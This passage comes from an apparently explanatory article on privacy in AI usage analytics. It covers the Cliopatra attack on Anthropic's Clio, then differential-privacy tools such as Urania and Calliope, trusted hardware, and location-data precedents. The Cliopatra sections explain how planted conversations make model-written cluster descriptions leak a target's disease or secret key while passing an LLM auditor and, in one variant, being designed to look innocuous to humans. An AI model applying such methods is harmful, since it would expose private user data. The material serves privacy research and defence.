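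The attack also works outside medicine. A second test with Claude models targeted programmers who had pasted a secret access key into a request. The attacker knew the company's name and the type of app, and recovered the 24-character key, which was too long to guess, in 56 of 100 cases. In the other 44, the first summary had left the key out. Each artificial request asked Claude to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the summaries more likely to include it.

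Planting conversations seems essential. Liu and colleagues had earlier tried to detect whether one conversation was present by comparing outputs with and without it. Annamalai and colleagues report that this method was mostly ineffective against Clio, even though the attacker was assumed to know every other conversation in the data.

### Why the auditor found nothing wrong

Annamalai and colleagues also ran Clio's auditing step on the descriptions from which the cautious attacker had extracted a disease. The attacker knew five symptoms and succeeded on 163 descriptions across the four model families. The auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score of 5, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that the ages, genders and illnesses were common. A more capable auditing model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better.

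Many of these ratings were reasonable on the auditor's scale, because thousands of people fit the description of a man in his forties with a cough and a lung disease. The description reveals one person's illness only to an attacker who wrote the other 49 conversations and therefore knows that the disease came from the fiftieth. The text of a description doesn't show how many real people it is about, so a better model reading the same text would probably miss the problem too.

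This also undermines the argument for several layers, which protect well when they fail independently. If each of three layers missed one private detail in ten, and the misses were unrelated, only one detail in 1,000 would get through. Cliopatra makes the layers fail together, because the same planted conversations fill the group, influence the models and produce a description that looks harmless to the auditor. Tamkin and colleagues had warned that failures might be correlated across stages, but they did not list planted conversations among the privacy risks.

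### Does the attack work on larger datasets?

Anthropic runs Clio on far more than 1,000 conversations. Annamalai and colleagues tested the attacker who knew five symptoms on larger datasets. With Claude models, the cautious attacker learned the disease of 26 out of 100 targets when the dataset held 1,000 conversations, 8 when it held 10,000, and 2 when it held 100,000.

The success rate falls as the dataset grows because the groups become more specific. The researchers kept the average group at 50 conversations, so 1,000 conversations made about 20 groups and 100,000 made about 2,000. Most medical questions may share a group when there are only 20, but when there are 2,000, a small difference in wording can separate the planted conversations from the target's.

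The 2% comes from only 100 targets, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a handful of certain disclosures is a serious breach. That is a fair criticism of a system that promises privacy to every user. But an individual user's chance of exposure in a dataset of this size is low, even if an attacker has singled that person out and knows five of their symptoms.

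Sampling lowers the chance further. Anthropic analyses a random sample of conversations, and the experiments assumed that the sample included the target's conversation. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to get about 49 into the sample. The target's conversation would still have a one-in-1,000 chance of being included, however many the attacker planted. If someone discussed the same illness in 50 separate conversations, the chance that the sample included at least one would be about 5%. People who keep returning to a sensitive subject are the most exposed, as are people who make regular trips in location data.

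The researchers' copy of Clio also set a minimum only for the number of conversations. The real Clio requires a minimum number of accounts as well, so an attacker would have to open or buy that many accounts.

### Anthropic's response

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic. They write that the company commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio.

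Ted, in *Research highlight*, called the attack a clever new version of one that has worked against k-anonymity for decades. Ted argued that privacy claims deserve the same treatment as new cryptographic protocols, which cryptographers would not take seriously without a proper security analysis. But Ted conceded that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic was probably not sharing the results publicly, presumably had reasonable internal security, and analysed only a sample of conversations. Ted objected that Anthropic's privacy analysis relied on none of these things and presented the design as safe in itself. Anthropic's help page for users, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, likewise describes a system that extracts "only general patterns and trends".

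Anthropic has since started publishing the results. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) announced in August that researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had designed their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers never saw the conversations, but Anthropic gave them the group descriptions and counts, then released the same files to everyone.

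Anthropic promised regular privacy audits in *Clio* (2024), the post that introduced the tool. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the work of a team from Imperial College London that it brought in for the 2026 release. The team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to identify users from the descriptions. It identified nobody, though it linked one group to a popular open-source program whose distinctive wording had carried over into the description.

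This audit is better evidence than the 2024 test because people were looking for leaks in data that Anthropic was about to publish. But the Imperial team received finished descriptions, so it could not plant conversations before Clio ran. Its failure to identify anyone is therefore little evidence about whether the Cliopatra attack would work.

Anthropic considered planted conversations in the list of threats it published with the audit, and judged the attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It reasoned that outsiders learn a study's dates and questions only afterwards, and that planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling, form a tight enough group, and produce results that get past automated and human review.

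The points about sampling and grouping are strong, and the results on larger datasets support them. The point about secrecy is weaker now that outsiders help design the studies. Annamalai and colleagues point out that a partner researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could use knowledge of the study to plant conversations. Anthropic's list includes an outsider who plants conversations and a dishonest researcher who words a study's questions to extract private details, but not a researcher who plants conversations.

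Automated review offers little reassurance, given the auditor's 163 misses. Human review might do better, and Anthropic's staff read every description before sharing it. Annamalai and colleagues designed a second version of the attack to evade human review by making the descriptions look innocuous. With Claude models, it worked on 25 of 100 targets, compared with 26 for the original, and only about 15% of its descriptions still contained an age, gender or symptom. They did not test whether human reviewers would find these descriptions suspicious.

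The two sides also disagree about how much planting is realistic. Annamalai and colleagues say that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on the difficulty of inserting many conversations, potentially millions. They cite Anthropic's September 2026 threat report as evidence that malicious actors routinely operate on this scale. But such actors usually expect money or influence, and few people would go to that much trouble for a small chance of learning one person's illness, though a prominent target could be an exception.

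### Larger groups and fixed categories

After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per group in future studies. It wanted to stop descriptions from revealing which software people use, but the change should also make the Cliopatra attack harder. In the 2024 design, the model that writes a description reads only 50 summaries from the group. If the minimum were 500 conversations, an attacker would have to plant 499, and the target's summary would have a 10% chance of being among the 50. The attacker could still learn that somebody else had joined the group, but would usually learn nothing about what that person wrote.

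Anthropic hides any category with too few users, but a reader can sometimes work out the missing figure. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. The company doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals a fact about an identifiable person. That seems reasonable for frustration, but it would be harder to defend if the hidden category were a diagnosis.

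Annamalai and colleagues describe a system at OpenAI that sorts conversations into fixed categories, rather than having a language model write descriptions of them, and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. A planted conversation can't make this system write out somebody's disease, because it publishes no free text. Fake accounts could still help a rare category reach 100 users, and the system can't reveal a use of the chatbot that nobody thought to list. Microsoft's system for studying health conversations is closer to Clio, because it uses language models to summarise conversations and name the groups. Annamalai and colleagues think the OpenAI and Microsoft systems are both vulnerable in principle, but they haven't attacked either one.

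## Can differential privacy protect statistics on AI use, and at what cost?

Fixed categories miss any chatbot use that nobody thought to list, and free-text descriptions can reveal what one person wrote. Researchers at Google have tried to avoid both problems by building differential privacy into tools that resemble Clio.

Google's mobility reports used a fixed list of places, but a chatbot developer has no such list of topics. If it takes the topics from the conversations themselves, a topic's name can expose someone no matter how much noise is added to its count. If a report includes the line "dizziness among beekeepers on blood pressure tablets: about 3", a beekeeper's neighbours can infer that he probably asked, even if the 3 is wrong.

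The usual remedy is private partition selection, which adds random noise to each label's count and publishes the label only if the result exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues use a version in which the noise has a fixed maximum. If each conversation can supply up to five labels, and the developer wants an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, their formula gives noise between −66 and 66 and a threshold of 66. A label from a single conversation passes only if the noise takes its maximum value, which happens about once in five million tries. A label from 67 conversations passes slightly more than half the time, and one from 133 always passes. A label from 40 conversations almost never passes, even if it is as harmless as "sourdough".

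### How Urania works

Urania, the Google design that Liu and colleagues published in 2025, can avoid taking the labels it publishes directly from the conversations. It describes each group using a list of about 200 keywords, which Google can take from public conversations or select privately from the data.

Suppose the beekeeper's question goes through Urania. A language model condenses it to a sentence of at most 20 words, and software turns that sentence into an embedding. A noisy form of k-means then chooses group centres so that no single conversation can move a centre far. Each conversation joins the group with the nearest centre, and the list of which conversations are in which group stays secret.

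Urania next adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size is below a minimum. Sometimes the noise lifts an empty group above that minimum. Urania gives such a group random keywords, because a blank description would reveal that nobody was in it.

For each remaining group, a language model picks up to five keywords from the list for each conversation in a sample. The beekeeper's conversation might get "medication", "health" and "side effects". Urania counts the keywords across the sample, adds noise to the count of every keyword on the list, and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A language model then writes a title and a two-sentence description from those keywords alone.

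One conversation can change five keyword counts by 1 each, so each count needs five times as much noise as it would if a conversation could supply only one keyword. With an ε of 1 for this step, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7. Across 200 keywords, noise alone will usually push the count of at least one unused keyword above 20. That noise hides a keyword that only the beekeeper supplied, but it can also hide a real theme that 15 people share.

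### Adding up the privacy loss

Clustering, group sizes and keyword counts each use the conversations, so each has its own ε. If one conversation can make the clustering result at most e^a times as likely, and the sizes that follow at most e^b times as likely, then it can make the pair at most e^a × e^b = e^(a+b) times as likely. The total for Urania is therefore

ε = ε(clustering) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords).

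Thousands of groups don't multiply the keyword term, because each conversation belongs to only one group and affects only that group's counts.

Like the percentage changes in Google's mobility reports, the written description adds nothing to the total. Let M be everything up to the choice of keywords, and let f be the language model that turns keywords into a description. For any set T of descriptions, let f⁻¹(T) be the keyword lists that lead to them. Then

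Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ f⁻¹(T)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ f⁻¹(T)] + δ.

The inequality is the original guarantee for the keywords, so the description has the same guarantee whatever the model does. Knop and Liu (2025) conclude in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that the model can't leak sensitive data, even under prompt injection. The model can't copy a sentence it never saw, but the choice of keywords can still reveal something about one conversation, and how much depends on ε.

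### What the protection costs

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared it with a simplified Clio they built with no formal protection. Topic coverage is the share of topics in the simplified Clio's summaries that also appeared in Urania's. The totals below include 1 for group sizes and 1 for choosing the keyword list.

| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topic coverage | Comparisons in which a model judge preferred Urania's summary |
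|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | Unlimited | 0.907 | – |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

Urania lost most of the topics before its privacy guarantee became strong. At a total ε of 5, an attacker who starts at even odds could still become 99.3% sure that a conversation is in the data.

Clustering caused much of the loss. As its ε shrinks, the noisy k-means finds fewer usable centres and puts many of them where there are no conversations. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strictest. Between the two weakest settings, the number of groups fell by 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering drops some kinds of conversation altogether, though they could not tell which.

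The choice of keyword list also affected coverage. At the second-weakest setting, coverage was 0.461 when software that scores words by how often they occur proposed the candidate keywords, and 0.589 when a language model proposed them.

The judges' preference for Urania reached 70% with one of the other keyword lists. Knop and Liu suggest that common keywords lead to shorter, more focused descriptions. But when a model scored each summary separately from 1 to 5, both tools averaged below 1.4, so the judges were choosing between two poor summaries.

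Some of Urania's labels fit the conversation poorly. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A word like "Russian" may not be among the 200 keywords. Liu and colleagues think human judges might notice such losses more readily than models.

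Their privacy test was weak. In half of 200 runs, they added one sensitive conversation to 99 others, then tried to tell from the summaries which runs included it. The AUC was 0.53 for Urania, with an ε of 21, and 0.58 for the simplified Clio. With so few runs, chance alone can easily shift an AUC by 0.04, so the test barely distinguishes the two tools.

### Urania against planted conversations

The Cliopatra attack, which fills a group with planted conversations, is a harder test. Annamalai and colleagues ran it against a version of Urania set up to favour the attacker. The keyword list was the list of possible diseases, so a single surviving keyword could reveal the disease. The table shows how often the cautious attacker's guesses were right.

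| | Claude | LLaMA | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Urania, ε = 50 | 65% | 58% | 71% | 100% |
| Urania, ε = 25 | 48% | 35% | 15% | 51% |

The baseline guess, made without seeing any descriptions, was right 22% of the time with one known symptom and 53% in a test with five. So at ε = 25, the attacker did little better with the descriptions than without them. At ε = 50, the attacker still learned a good deal from the descriptions, and with Qwen models every guess was correct. Peter Kairouz of Google worked on both Cliopatra and Urania, so the test was not independent.

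An ε of 25 is almost worthless as a worst-case guarantee, because it allows one conversation to make an output e^25, or about 72 billion, times as likely. But Urania divides that ε among several steps, and then among several keywords, which may explain why it still helped.

Suppose the keyword counts get 10 of the total ε of 25. Each conversation can contribute up to five keywords, so each count gets the noise for an ε of 2. The 49 planted conversations name no disease, so the target's disease has a true count of 1 and the other 46 diseases have a count of 0. Noise raises each of those 46 counts to at least 1 about 12% of the time, so five or six wrong diseases will typically have a count that high. The right disease ranks first only about 16% of the time. If every ε doubles, for a total of 50, noise raises a wrong disease's count to at least 1 only 2% of the time, and the right disease ranks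 first about two times in three.

The noise therefore gave more protection than the formal guarantee requires, at least against this attack. A better attack might combine the keywords with the group sizes, or use several releases of the same data, and a guarantee at ε = 25 rules out almost nothing. Annamalai and colleagues call such values inadequate in the worst case and chose them mainly for comparison with Clio's auditing model.

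All of these figures describe the protection for a single conversation, not for a user. Google's critics found the same limitation in its 2016 trip data, where the stated ε applied to a route rather than a person. If someone discusses an illness in 50 conversations, the ε for all of them together can be 50 times as large. Liu and colleagues list protection for a user's whole history as an open problem.

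### Urania on real conversations

Google has since used Urania on its Gemini chatbot. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images. They report a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, so an attacker who starts at even odds would end up at most 51% sure. They dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations and still published results for about 800 groups, with titles such as "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing".

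Random sampling, which also limits attacks on Clio, probably explains how so small an ε left so much detail. If each conversation enters the analysis with probability q, and the analysis has a given ε for the conversations in it, the overall figure is

ε(overall) = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

At a sampling rate of one in 1,000, for example, an ε of 3.7 within the sample becomes 0.039 overall. The smaller figure applies only if the attacker doesn't know which conversations are in the sample. For a user with 50 conversations, the limit rises to an ε of 2, or 88% certainty for the attacker, which is still far stronger protection than any setting in the original tests provided.

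Because of this protection, Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not read any conversations to check whether the model had classified them correctly, so they treat their results as showing directions and rough rankings. The protection also prevented them from telling whether a person came back for a second conversation, so they could not study how people learn to use the tool.

### Finding labels without clustering

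*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a newer Google design, drops the step that hurt Urania most. A language model extracts a short summary and a few keywords from each conversation, and private partition selection removes the rare keywords. A model then proposes topics from the remaining keywords and sorts the summaries into those topics. The process repeats within each topic to produce subtopics, and the total ε is the sum of the values for each level.

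When ε is small, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader. If none survive, the model generates topics from its general knowledge, and the list is still sensible. At the same ε, Urania produces something closer to a random division of the data. In tests on several datasets, Cohen and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on Urania, found that Calliope matched or beat Urania, depending on the measure. Its advantage was clearest when ε was small. Calliope can also protect all of a person's data if the developer limits how much each person contributes.

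Rare topics remain difficult because they don't reach the threshold. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google and the University of Virginia, fills some of the gaps. It first discovers categories privately, then uses a model to suggest plausible categories that are missing. If the symptoms found in the data include headache and fever, the model might add dizziness. The model suggests "dizziness" without seeing the conversations, so publishing the word reveals nothing about the beekeeper. Only the number of people who reported it depends on the conversations, and SHIP adds noise to that number.

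SHIP then releases an artificial table that roughly preserves the relationships between categories, such as which medical tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. Chen and colleagues had an AI agent answer factual questions about WildChat using only this table. The agent's accuracy averaged 12.7 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. SHIP will still miss uses of the chatbot that are both rare and hard to imagine, because too few people share them for private discovery and no model suggests them.

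### Keeping the text from the developer

Urania and its successors protect what a company publishes but not the conversations it still holds. In October 2025 Google announced a system called provably private insights, which is meant to protect those conversations too for some of its products. It runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read.

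Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe its use in Recorder, a Google Pixel app that records and transcribes speech. If a user has turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, the phone may encrypt a transcript and upload it with a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service, itself inside a TEE, gives the decryption key only to those programs. One of them, the small language model Gemma 3 4B, sorts each transcript into a topic such as "reminder" or "business meeting". Another adds up the topics and applies the noise, and only the noisy totals leave the TEE.

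Google can change the question it asks the model at any time, but even a question designed to single out one person would produce only a noisy total. In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a talk at a USENIX conference in June 2026, Tandon gives the example of a transcript that the model labels "alien encounter". The system withholds that label because too few people share it.

Lagzdin and Ramage give an ε of 1 per user for their published chart of topics, which would leave an attacker who starts at even odds at most 73% sure. The technical description, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), gives a narrower guarantee, which covers a single upload from one device. The two statements agree only if each person's data arrives in one upload for the period the chart covers. If a phone uploaded once a week and Google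 published a chart each week at ε = 1, the total ε for that person would reach 52 in a year. Google plans to regroup each person's uploads inside the TEE so that developers can choose to protect a longer period, such as a whole week.

### What outsiders can check

Google has published the source code of the programs that handle the data. Anyone can rebuild them and compare the result with a public log that is hard to alter without detection. Before uploading, the phone checks that the key service's software and the list of permitted programs appear in that log. The processor supplies cryptographic proof of which software it is running. The permitted settings include ε, δ and the number of times Google may use each upload, so outsiders can check those too. The settings don't include the question Google asks the model, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever the question is.

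Outsiders still have to take several things on trust. Cheu and colleagues assume that the processor's manufacturer is independent of Google and does not collude with it. Their system does not yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as how long a program runs, which parts of memory it uses, or the size of an encrypted file. Outsiders cannot verify that Google deletes uploads on time. Tandon acknowledges that researchers know of attacks on the current hardware.

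Fake users are a smaller problem here than they were for Clio, but only because Google adds noise at every step that depends on the data. The system limits how many topics one upload can count towards, and by default it sets that limit so that about 83% of uploads fall at or below it. Cheu and colleagues show how an exact limit could reveal a secret. Suppose Alice's upload contains either one ordinary topic or that topic and an embarrassing one, and an attacker adds 82 fake uploads with one topic and 17 with two. If Alice's upload has one topic, 83 of the 100 uploads do, and the limit would be 1. If it has two, the limit would be 2. Google therefore adds noise to the choice of limit as well.

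The system's capacity is also small compared with the size of a chatbot log. According to Tandon, it runs on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 inputs at a time. Google wants to move it to faster chips, which would allow larger models and the kind of private clustering Urania uses.

Recorder's transcripts start out on the phone, which makes it easier to keep them from Google. If a chatbot company keeps an ordinary usage log, its staff may be able to read the prompts in it, no matter how securely the company produces its statistics.

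### Adding encrypted numbers

In May 2026 Google described a way to protect individual data even if someone breaks into the TEE. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), each device encrypts its number so that the server can add up the encrypted numbers without decrypting any of them.

In a simplified version, three phones hold the values 1, 0 and 1. Each adds a secret random number (17, 42 and 8) and sends the result (18, 42 and 9) to a server, which adds the results to get 69. If the server then receives only the sum of the secret numbers, 67, it can subtract to get the total, 2, but can't determine which phones held a 1. In the real system, small groups of devices hold the information needed to unlock the total, which already includes differential privacy noise when it is unlocked. Earlier systems of this kind required phones to stay online for several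 rounds of messages, but here each phone submits its data in a single message.

The first use is for Android SafetyCore, which helps phones warn their owners about unwanted content. Google wants to measure how well its detection models work without seeing what triggered a warning. The method suits this task because the phone has already examined the content and needs to send only numbers. Free text is harder because a model has to process it first to produce numbers that can be added up. If the phone can't run a good enough model, the text still has to go to a TEE, and its secrecy again depends on the hardware. Gascón and Raykova say they are looking for ways to extend the method to other computations.

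## Which findings about location data carry over to AI usage logs?

Some findings about location data don't transfer to AI usage logs because they depend on how people move. The table lists the assumptions behind the findings separately. "Measured" means researchers have tested the point on chatbot data, and "inferred" means it follows from how the attack works or from tests on other kinds of data.

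| Finding about location data | What it assumes | Does a usage log fit? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few known places and times single out most people | A code links each person's records, and people's combinations of places differ | Yes, if the log keeps a code for each user | Partly measured: researchers have linked prompts by their text and named some authors, but not counted how many known prompts it takes |
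| An attacker can tell whether someone is in a set of counts | The person adds to many counts, and each has little noise | Yes | Inferred |
| An attacker can rebuild paths from counts | Everyone is in one place at a time and moves predictably | Mostly no | Inferred |
| Large groups hide their members | The other members are real people | No, because anyone can open accounts | Measured on a copy of Clio |
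| Noise and a cap on each person protect a day's activity | The categories exist before the data, and most people stay under the cap | Only where a fixed list will do | Inferred from Google's search statistics |

### Telling whether a user is in the counts

Membership inference should carry over almost unchanged. In the trip-count test by Houssiau and colleagues, the result depended on how many counts the target had contributed to and how much noise each count contained. The calculation didn't use geographic information, so it would work the same way on counts of topics.

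Similar attacks have succeeded on data without locations. Pyrgelis and colleagues describe earlier work by Homer and others, who could tell whether a person had taken part in a disease study by comparing that person's DNA with the study's published averages. *DeSIA* (2025) extends an attack on fixed tables of statistics so that it can also infer whether a person's data was included.

Suppose a developer publishes a weekly count of the users who raised each of 1,000 topics. One user can add at most 1 to each count. Each count gets Laplace noise with a scale of 2, which gives it an ε of 0.5. Someone who raised 20 topics that week changed 20 counts, so the total ε for that person is 20 × 0.5 = 10. If the developer counts only four of each user's topics, the total is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

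The third column below applies the earlier limit, e^ε/(1 + e^ε), for an attacker who starts at even odds. The last column shows how often an attacker using the best statistical test would be right. This calculation assumes that the attacker knows exactly how many other users raised each topic and which of the target's topics the developer counted.

| Topics counted for one user | Total ε for the week | Limit on the attacker's certainty | How often the attacker would be right |
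|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 61% |
| 4 (with the cap) | 2 | 88% | 68% |
| 20 (no cap) | 10 | 99.995% | 85% |

Without the cap, even an ε of 10 would not hold for every user, because someone could raise all 1,000 topics. A guarantee that covers everyone would have an ε of 500.

The cap makes topics that mainly interest heavy users look less popular than they are, because the developer discards 16 of the heavy user's 20 topics. The developer could instead keep all 20 and still give this user an ε of 2 by adding five times as much noise. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 14, which hardly matters for a topic with 1,000 users but is more than a quarter of the count for a topic with 50. Cheu and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in their system, where a cap that is too low biases the results and one that is too high adds needless noise.

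A developer could also shrink each person's contribution without dropping any topics. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) does this with Yelp reviews by adding up each reviewer's contributions across all categories and reducing the total to a fixed limit, such as 1 or 2. With a limit of 1, the user with 20 topics would add a twentieth to each count, and the same noise would give that user a total ε of 0.5. The counts would then measure how people divide their attention rather than how many people raised each topic.

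*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing artificial data with differential privacy, argues that a guarantee for a whole user is often the easiest to interpret. It also explains that keeping only one record per user turns a guarantee for each record into a guarantee for each user. Tucker-Ray and colleagues report an ε of 0.04 per conversation for Gemini. That guarantee would have covered everything a user contributed to the study if they had kept at most one conversation from each user.

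Topic counts may also help an attacker because most people raise only a few topics. The London travellers studied by Pyrgelis and colleagues each used about 20 of 582 stations in four weeks, while the San Francisco taxis each covered about 78 of 100 map squares in three weeks. In groups of 100, an attacker who knew some people's real movements that week and chose the best classifier for each target reached an average AUC of 0.84 for travellers and 0.72 for taxis. The researchers concluded that membership inference is easier on sparse data. Someone who raises 20 of 1,000 topics is more like the travellers than the taxis, but nobody seems to have tested the attack on topic counts.

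One of the location attacks needs a map, because Guan and colleagues practised it on artificial travellers who moved between neighbouring places. To use their method on AI logs, an attacker would need to know which topics tend to interest the same people. Public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, could provide that information, whereas few outsiders can get other people's phone records.

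### Rebuilding a user's history from topic counts

Trajectory recovery, the attack that reassembles people's paths from counts, is likely to work poorly on AI usage logs. The version by Xu and colleagues needs everyone to be in exactly one place in every half hour, so that each path has one next position. Even phone records have gaps. The phone operator's customers averaged 261 records in a week of 336 half hours, and Xu and colleagues filled the gaps by assuming that people moved in a straight line between known positions.

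Chatbot logs have far larger gaps than location data. The WildChat users that Pham and colleagues studied averaged seven conversations each in data from 2024 and 2025. A user may send nothing for a month and then ask about a tax form, a wedding speech and a broken boiler within half an hour, so filling the gaps would mean inventing almost the whole history.

An attacker could treat hours without chatbot use as one more topic, but this would make the attack look more successful than it was. Pyrgelis and colleagues did something similar with the London travellers, assigning them to an extra "place" whenever they were not entering or leaving a station. Although these were the 10,000 busiest cards, the average one appeared in only 115 of 672 hours. Someone who always guessed that a card was not in use would be right 83% of the time without learning anything about the traveller's journeys. Similarly,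 a reconstruction of a chatbot user's activity could be correct for nearly every hour without identifying anything the user asked about.

The rule for daytime movement doesn't carry over to AI usage logs either. People who are travelling often keep going in the same direction, but a question about sourdough doesn't make any particular subject likely to come next.

Xu and colleagues attributed their success to two features of the data: each person's records follow a pattern, and the patterns differ between people. Other researchers have found both features in card payments, app use and web browsing, so Xu and colleagues warned that the same leak could be widespread in published statistics. They left testing this to future work.

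Their argument is strongest for the last step of the attack, which links each day's path to the next day's by similarity. People return to the same projects and worries, which helped Pham and colleagues partly sort anonymous conversations by author. But their software had the full text of each conversation. Someone with only topic counts would first have to rebuild each person's day, which is very difficult with chatbot data.

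### What makes usage logs riskier

A phone record contains a place and a time, but a prompt can contain the writer's name, employer and diagnosis, so someone who reads it may not need any other information to identify the writer. This difference matters most for raw logs and written descriptions based on them, because a count of people who asked about dizziness, for example, doesn't include what any of them wrote.

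The categories are also harder to define than a list of phone towers, and private methods of discovering them miss rare topics. Adding detail makes these methods miss more. The method of Chen and colleagues divides part of its privacy budget equally among every attribute and level of detail. Four attributes with three levels each make 12 steps, and each step needs about 3.5 times as much noise as a single step using that whole part of the budget. More noise raises the threshold for publishing a category.

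Outsiders can add records to a usage log by opening accounts, which is how Annamalai and colleagues defeated Clio's minimum group size. Fake accounts also make an all-knowing attacker more plausible, because someone who supplied nearly all the users on a rare chatbot topic would know nearly all of the true count. Noise would still protect the real user in that case, but uncertainty about other people's behaviour no longer would.

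Heavy users face a higher re-identification risk because they contribute much more data. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised trial, found that participants averaged between 1 and 28 minutes of use a day, with most towards the lower end. In data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that people who were active on more days also had more conversations per day and sent more messages in each. Someone who uses the chatbot on five times as many days will therefore tend to have more than five times as many conversations.

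Sensitive use can be concentrated in the same way. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used software to check about 6,000 heavy users' conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as pet names. Most of these users rarely or never triggered it, but some in the top tenth triggered it in more than half of their conversations.

A weekly cap does little to protect someone who keeps returning to one subject, just as it does little for someone who makes weekly trips to dialysis. Suppose loneliness is one of the developer's 1,000 topics, and a user talks about it every week. That one topic fits under the cap of four, so the user is in the loneliness count all year, with a total ε of 52 × 0.5 = 26. The all-knowing attacker would be right about 95% of the time. To prevent this, the developer would have to limit each person's contributions over the whole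 year or add more noise every week.

### What makes them safer

Many prompts are too short and ordinary to identify anyone. In the collections that Pham and colleagues compiled, the median conversation contained between 21 and 58 words from the user. The collections they list from earlier research on identifying authors had medians of 274 words for film reviews, 335 for blog posts and 510 for news articles. One collection of Reddit posts had a median of 43 words, but its average of 300 posts per person compensated for their short length.

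Tests on public chat logs may also overstate the risk to an ordinary user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that WildChat users most closely resemble the highly active users of Bing Copilot. If so, a typical Copilot user has probably left less text to match than the people in Pham's experiments.

Outsiders also know much less about someone's prompts than about their movements. Neighbours see a person leave for work, and friends post photographs of them in restaurants, but most people type their prompts on a private screen. To adapt Guan's attack to topic counts, an attacker would need to know some of the subjects the person raised and in which weeks.

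Other people sometimes know what a person has asked an AI. A partner may see the screen, and an employer may be able to read conversations on a work account. Some people publish their own conversations, and one of the collections that Pham and colleagues used contains more than 140,000 that users had chosen to share. A friend could also guess that someone who is getting divorced and training for a marathon has asked about both. Each wrong guess would weaken the attack, because it would add noise from a count to which the target did not contribute.

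### Google's symptom-search data

The closest precedent for publishing counts of chatbot topics is another pandemic release from Google, which covered web searches. As with prompts, people type searches freely and often ask about private matters. *Google COVID-19 Search Trends Symptoms Dataset* (Bavadekar, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google published the relative number of searches for about 400 symptoms, such as cough and fever, by country, state and county.

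Google let each person add at most 1 to any count, and to no more than three counts a day at each geographic level, and ignored anything beyond that. It then added Laplace noise with a scale of 3/ε, because one person could change up to three counts.

| Figure | ε for one person's day | Scale of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom counts, country | 0.168 | 17.9 |
| Symptom counts, state | 0.37 | 8.1 |
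| Symptom counts, county | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Number of people searching for anything, all levels | 0.042 | 71 to 435 |
| Total | 1.68 | |

Google divided each symptom count by the number of people who had searched for anything in that area, so that an area would not look sicker just because more people searched there. With a total ε of 1.68, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that the data include a given person's searches from a given day can become at most 84% sure. With the same noise but no cap, someone who searched for 20 symptoms in one place on one day would have had a total ε of about 11, close to that of the chatbot user with 20 topics.

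This was workable because Google compiled a fixed list of symptoms in advance. The presence of "fever" in the published data therefore revealed nothing about anyone. As in the mobility reports, Google could add noise to every count, including zeros, and used none of its privacy budget to discover categories. The list was also narrow enough for a low cap. About 75% of users searched for three or fewer symptoms in a day, so the cap removed relatively little data.

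For rare symptoms whose daily counts were too noisy, Google summed a week of counts before adding noise, so the same amount of noise applied to a larger number. It also dropped any figure that had less than a 50% chance of being within 25% of its true value. At county level, a count of roughly ten searches could meet that standard. Noise therefore provided the protection that other releases get from a large minimum group size.

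Google could publish data for smaller areas when it used fewer categories. *Google COVID-19 Vaccination Search Insights* (Bavadekar, Boulanger and colleagues, 2021) describes a later dataset with only three: all searches about COVID-19 vaccination, searches about how to get vaccinated, and searches about safety and side effects. Google could publish these weekly for US postal codes in all but the smallest counties, with an ε of 2.19 and a δ of 0.00001 for one person's searches in a day. A machine-learning model sorted the searches into categories, much as a language model can sort conversations.

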